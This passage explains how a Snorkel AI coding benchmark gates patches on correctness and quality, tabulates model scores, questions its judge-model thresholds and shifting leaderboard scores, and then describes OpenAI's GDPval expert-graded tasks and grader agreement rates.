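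A patch has to get through up to six gates. Two concern correctness: tests written in advance and tests written for the patch. The other four concern quality: a rubric for the task, unnecessary code, the project's conventions, and a comparison with an expert's solution. There are no weights, so one failed gate is enough to fail the patch. Snorkel AI reports the results with and without the quality gates:

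| Model | Correct | Correct and good enough | Share of correct work that is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |

The table suggests that METR's finding still holds for much newer models, although here models judge the quality. More than a third of Opus 5.5's correct work fails a quality gate. Across all 23 models on the leaderboard, the rank correlation between the scores for correct work and acceptable work is about 0.86, partly because work must be correct to count toward either score. The exceptions are large enough to matter to a buyer. For example, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.7 Flash produce correct work equally often, but Opus 4.8 produces acceptable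 work twice as often.

Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge the code's general quality and its fit with the project's conventions, and the benchmark averages their scores. Any score above 2 out of 5 passes, a low threshold that the talk compares to a grade better than a D. Snorkel AI says human reviewers helped set the threshold but gives no rate of agreement with them.

The agent that writes the tests gets a more specific check. For each task, it has to accept the reference solution three times out of three and reject an empty patch three times out of three. This is a modest requirement, since an agent whose tests wrongly rejected the reference one time in five would still accept it all three times about half the time (0.8^3 = 51%). The check also doesn't include other correct solutions, which are the reason for writing the tests afterwards.

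Scores from different dates may not be comparable. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 29.1% and Grok 4.5 had 17.2%, but on the current leaderboard they have 34.7% and 23.2%. Both scores rose by about six points, which suggests that the tasks, settings or grading changed, but Snorkel AI doesn't explain the change on the leaderboard. It acknowledges that the grading involves chance, and advises people who need identical results every time to use something else.

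### GDPval: experts without tests

A legal brief or a sales presentation may contain nothing for a test to run. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, uses tasks that experienced professionals set from their own occupations. Other professionals grade a model's work solely by comparing it with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and deciding whether one is better.

OpenAI also built a model to imitate these graders. It agreed with a human expert about 66% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time. On this kind of work, a judge model can't be expected to agree with experts much more often than they agree with each other, and a benchmark that reports 99% agreement should explain how its annotators reached their verdicts.
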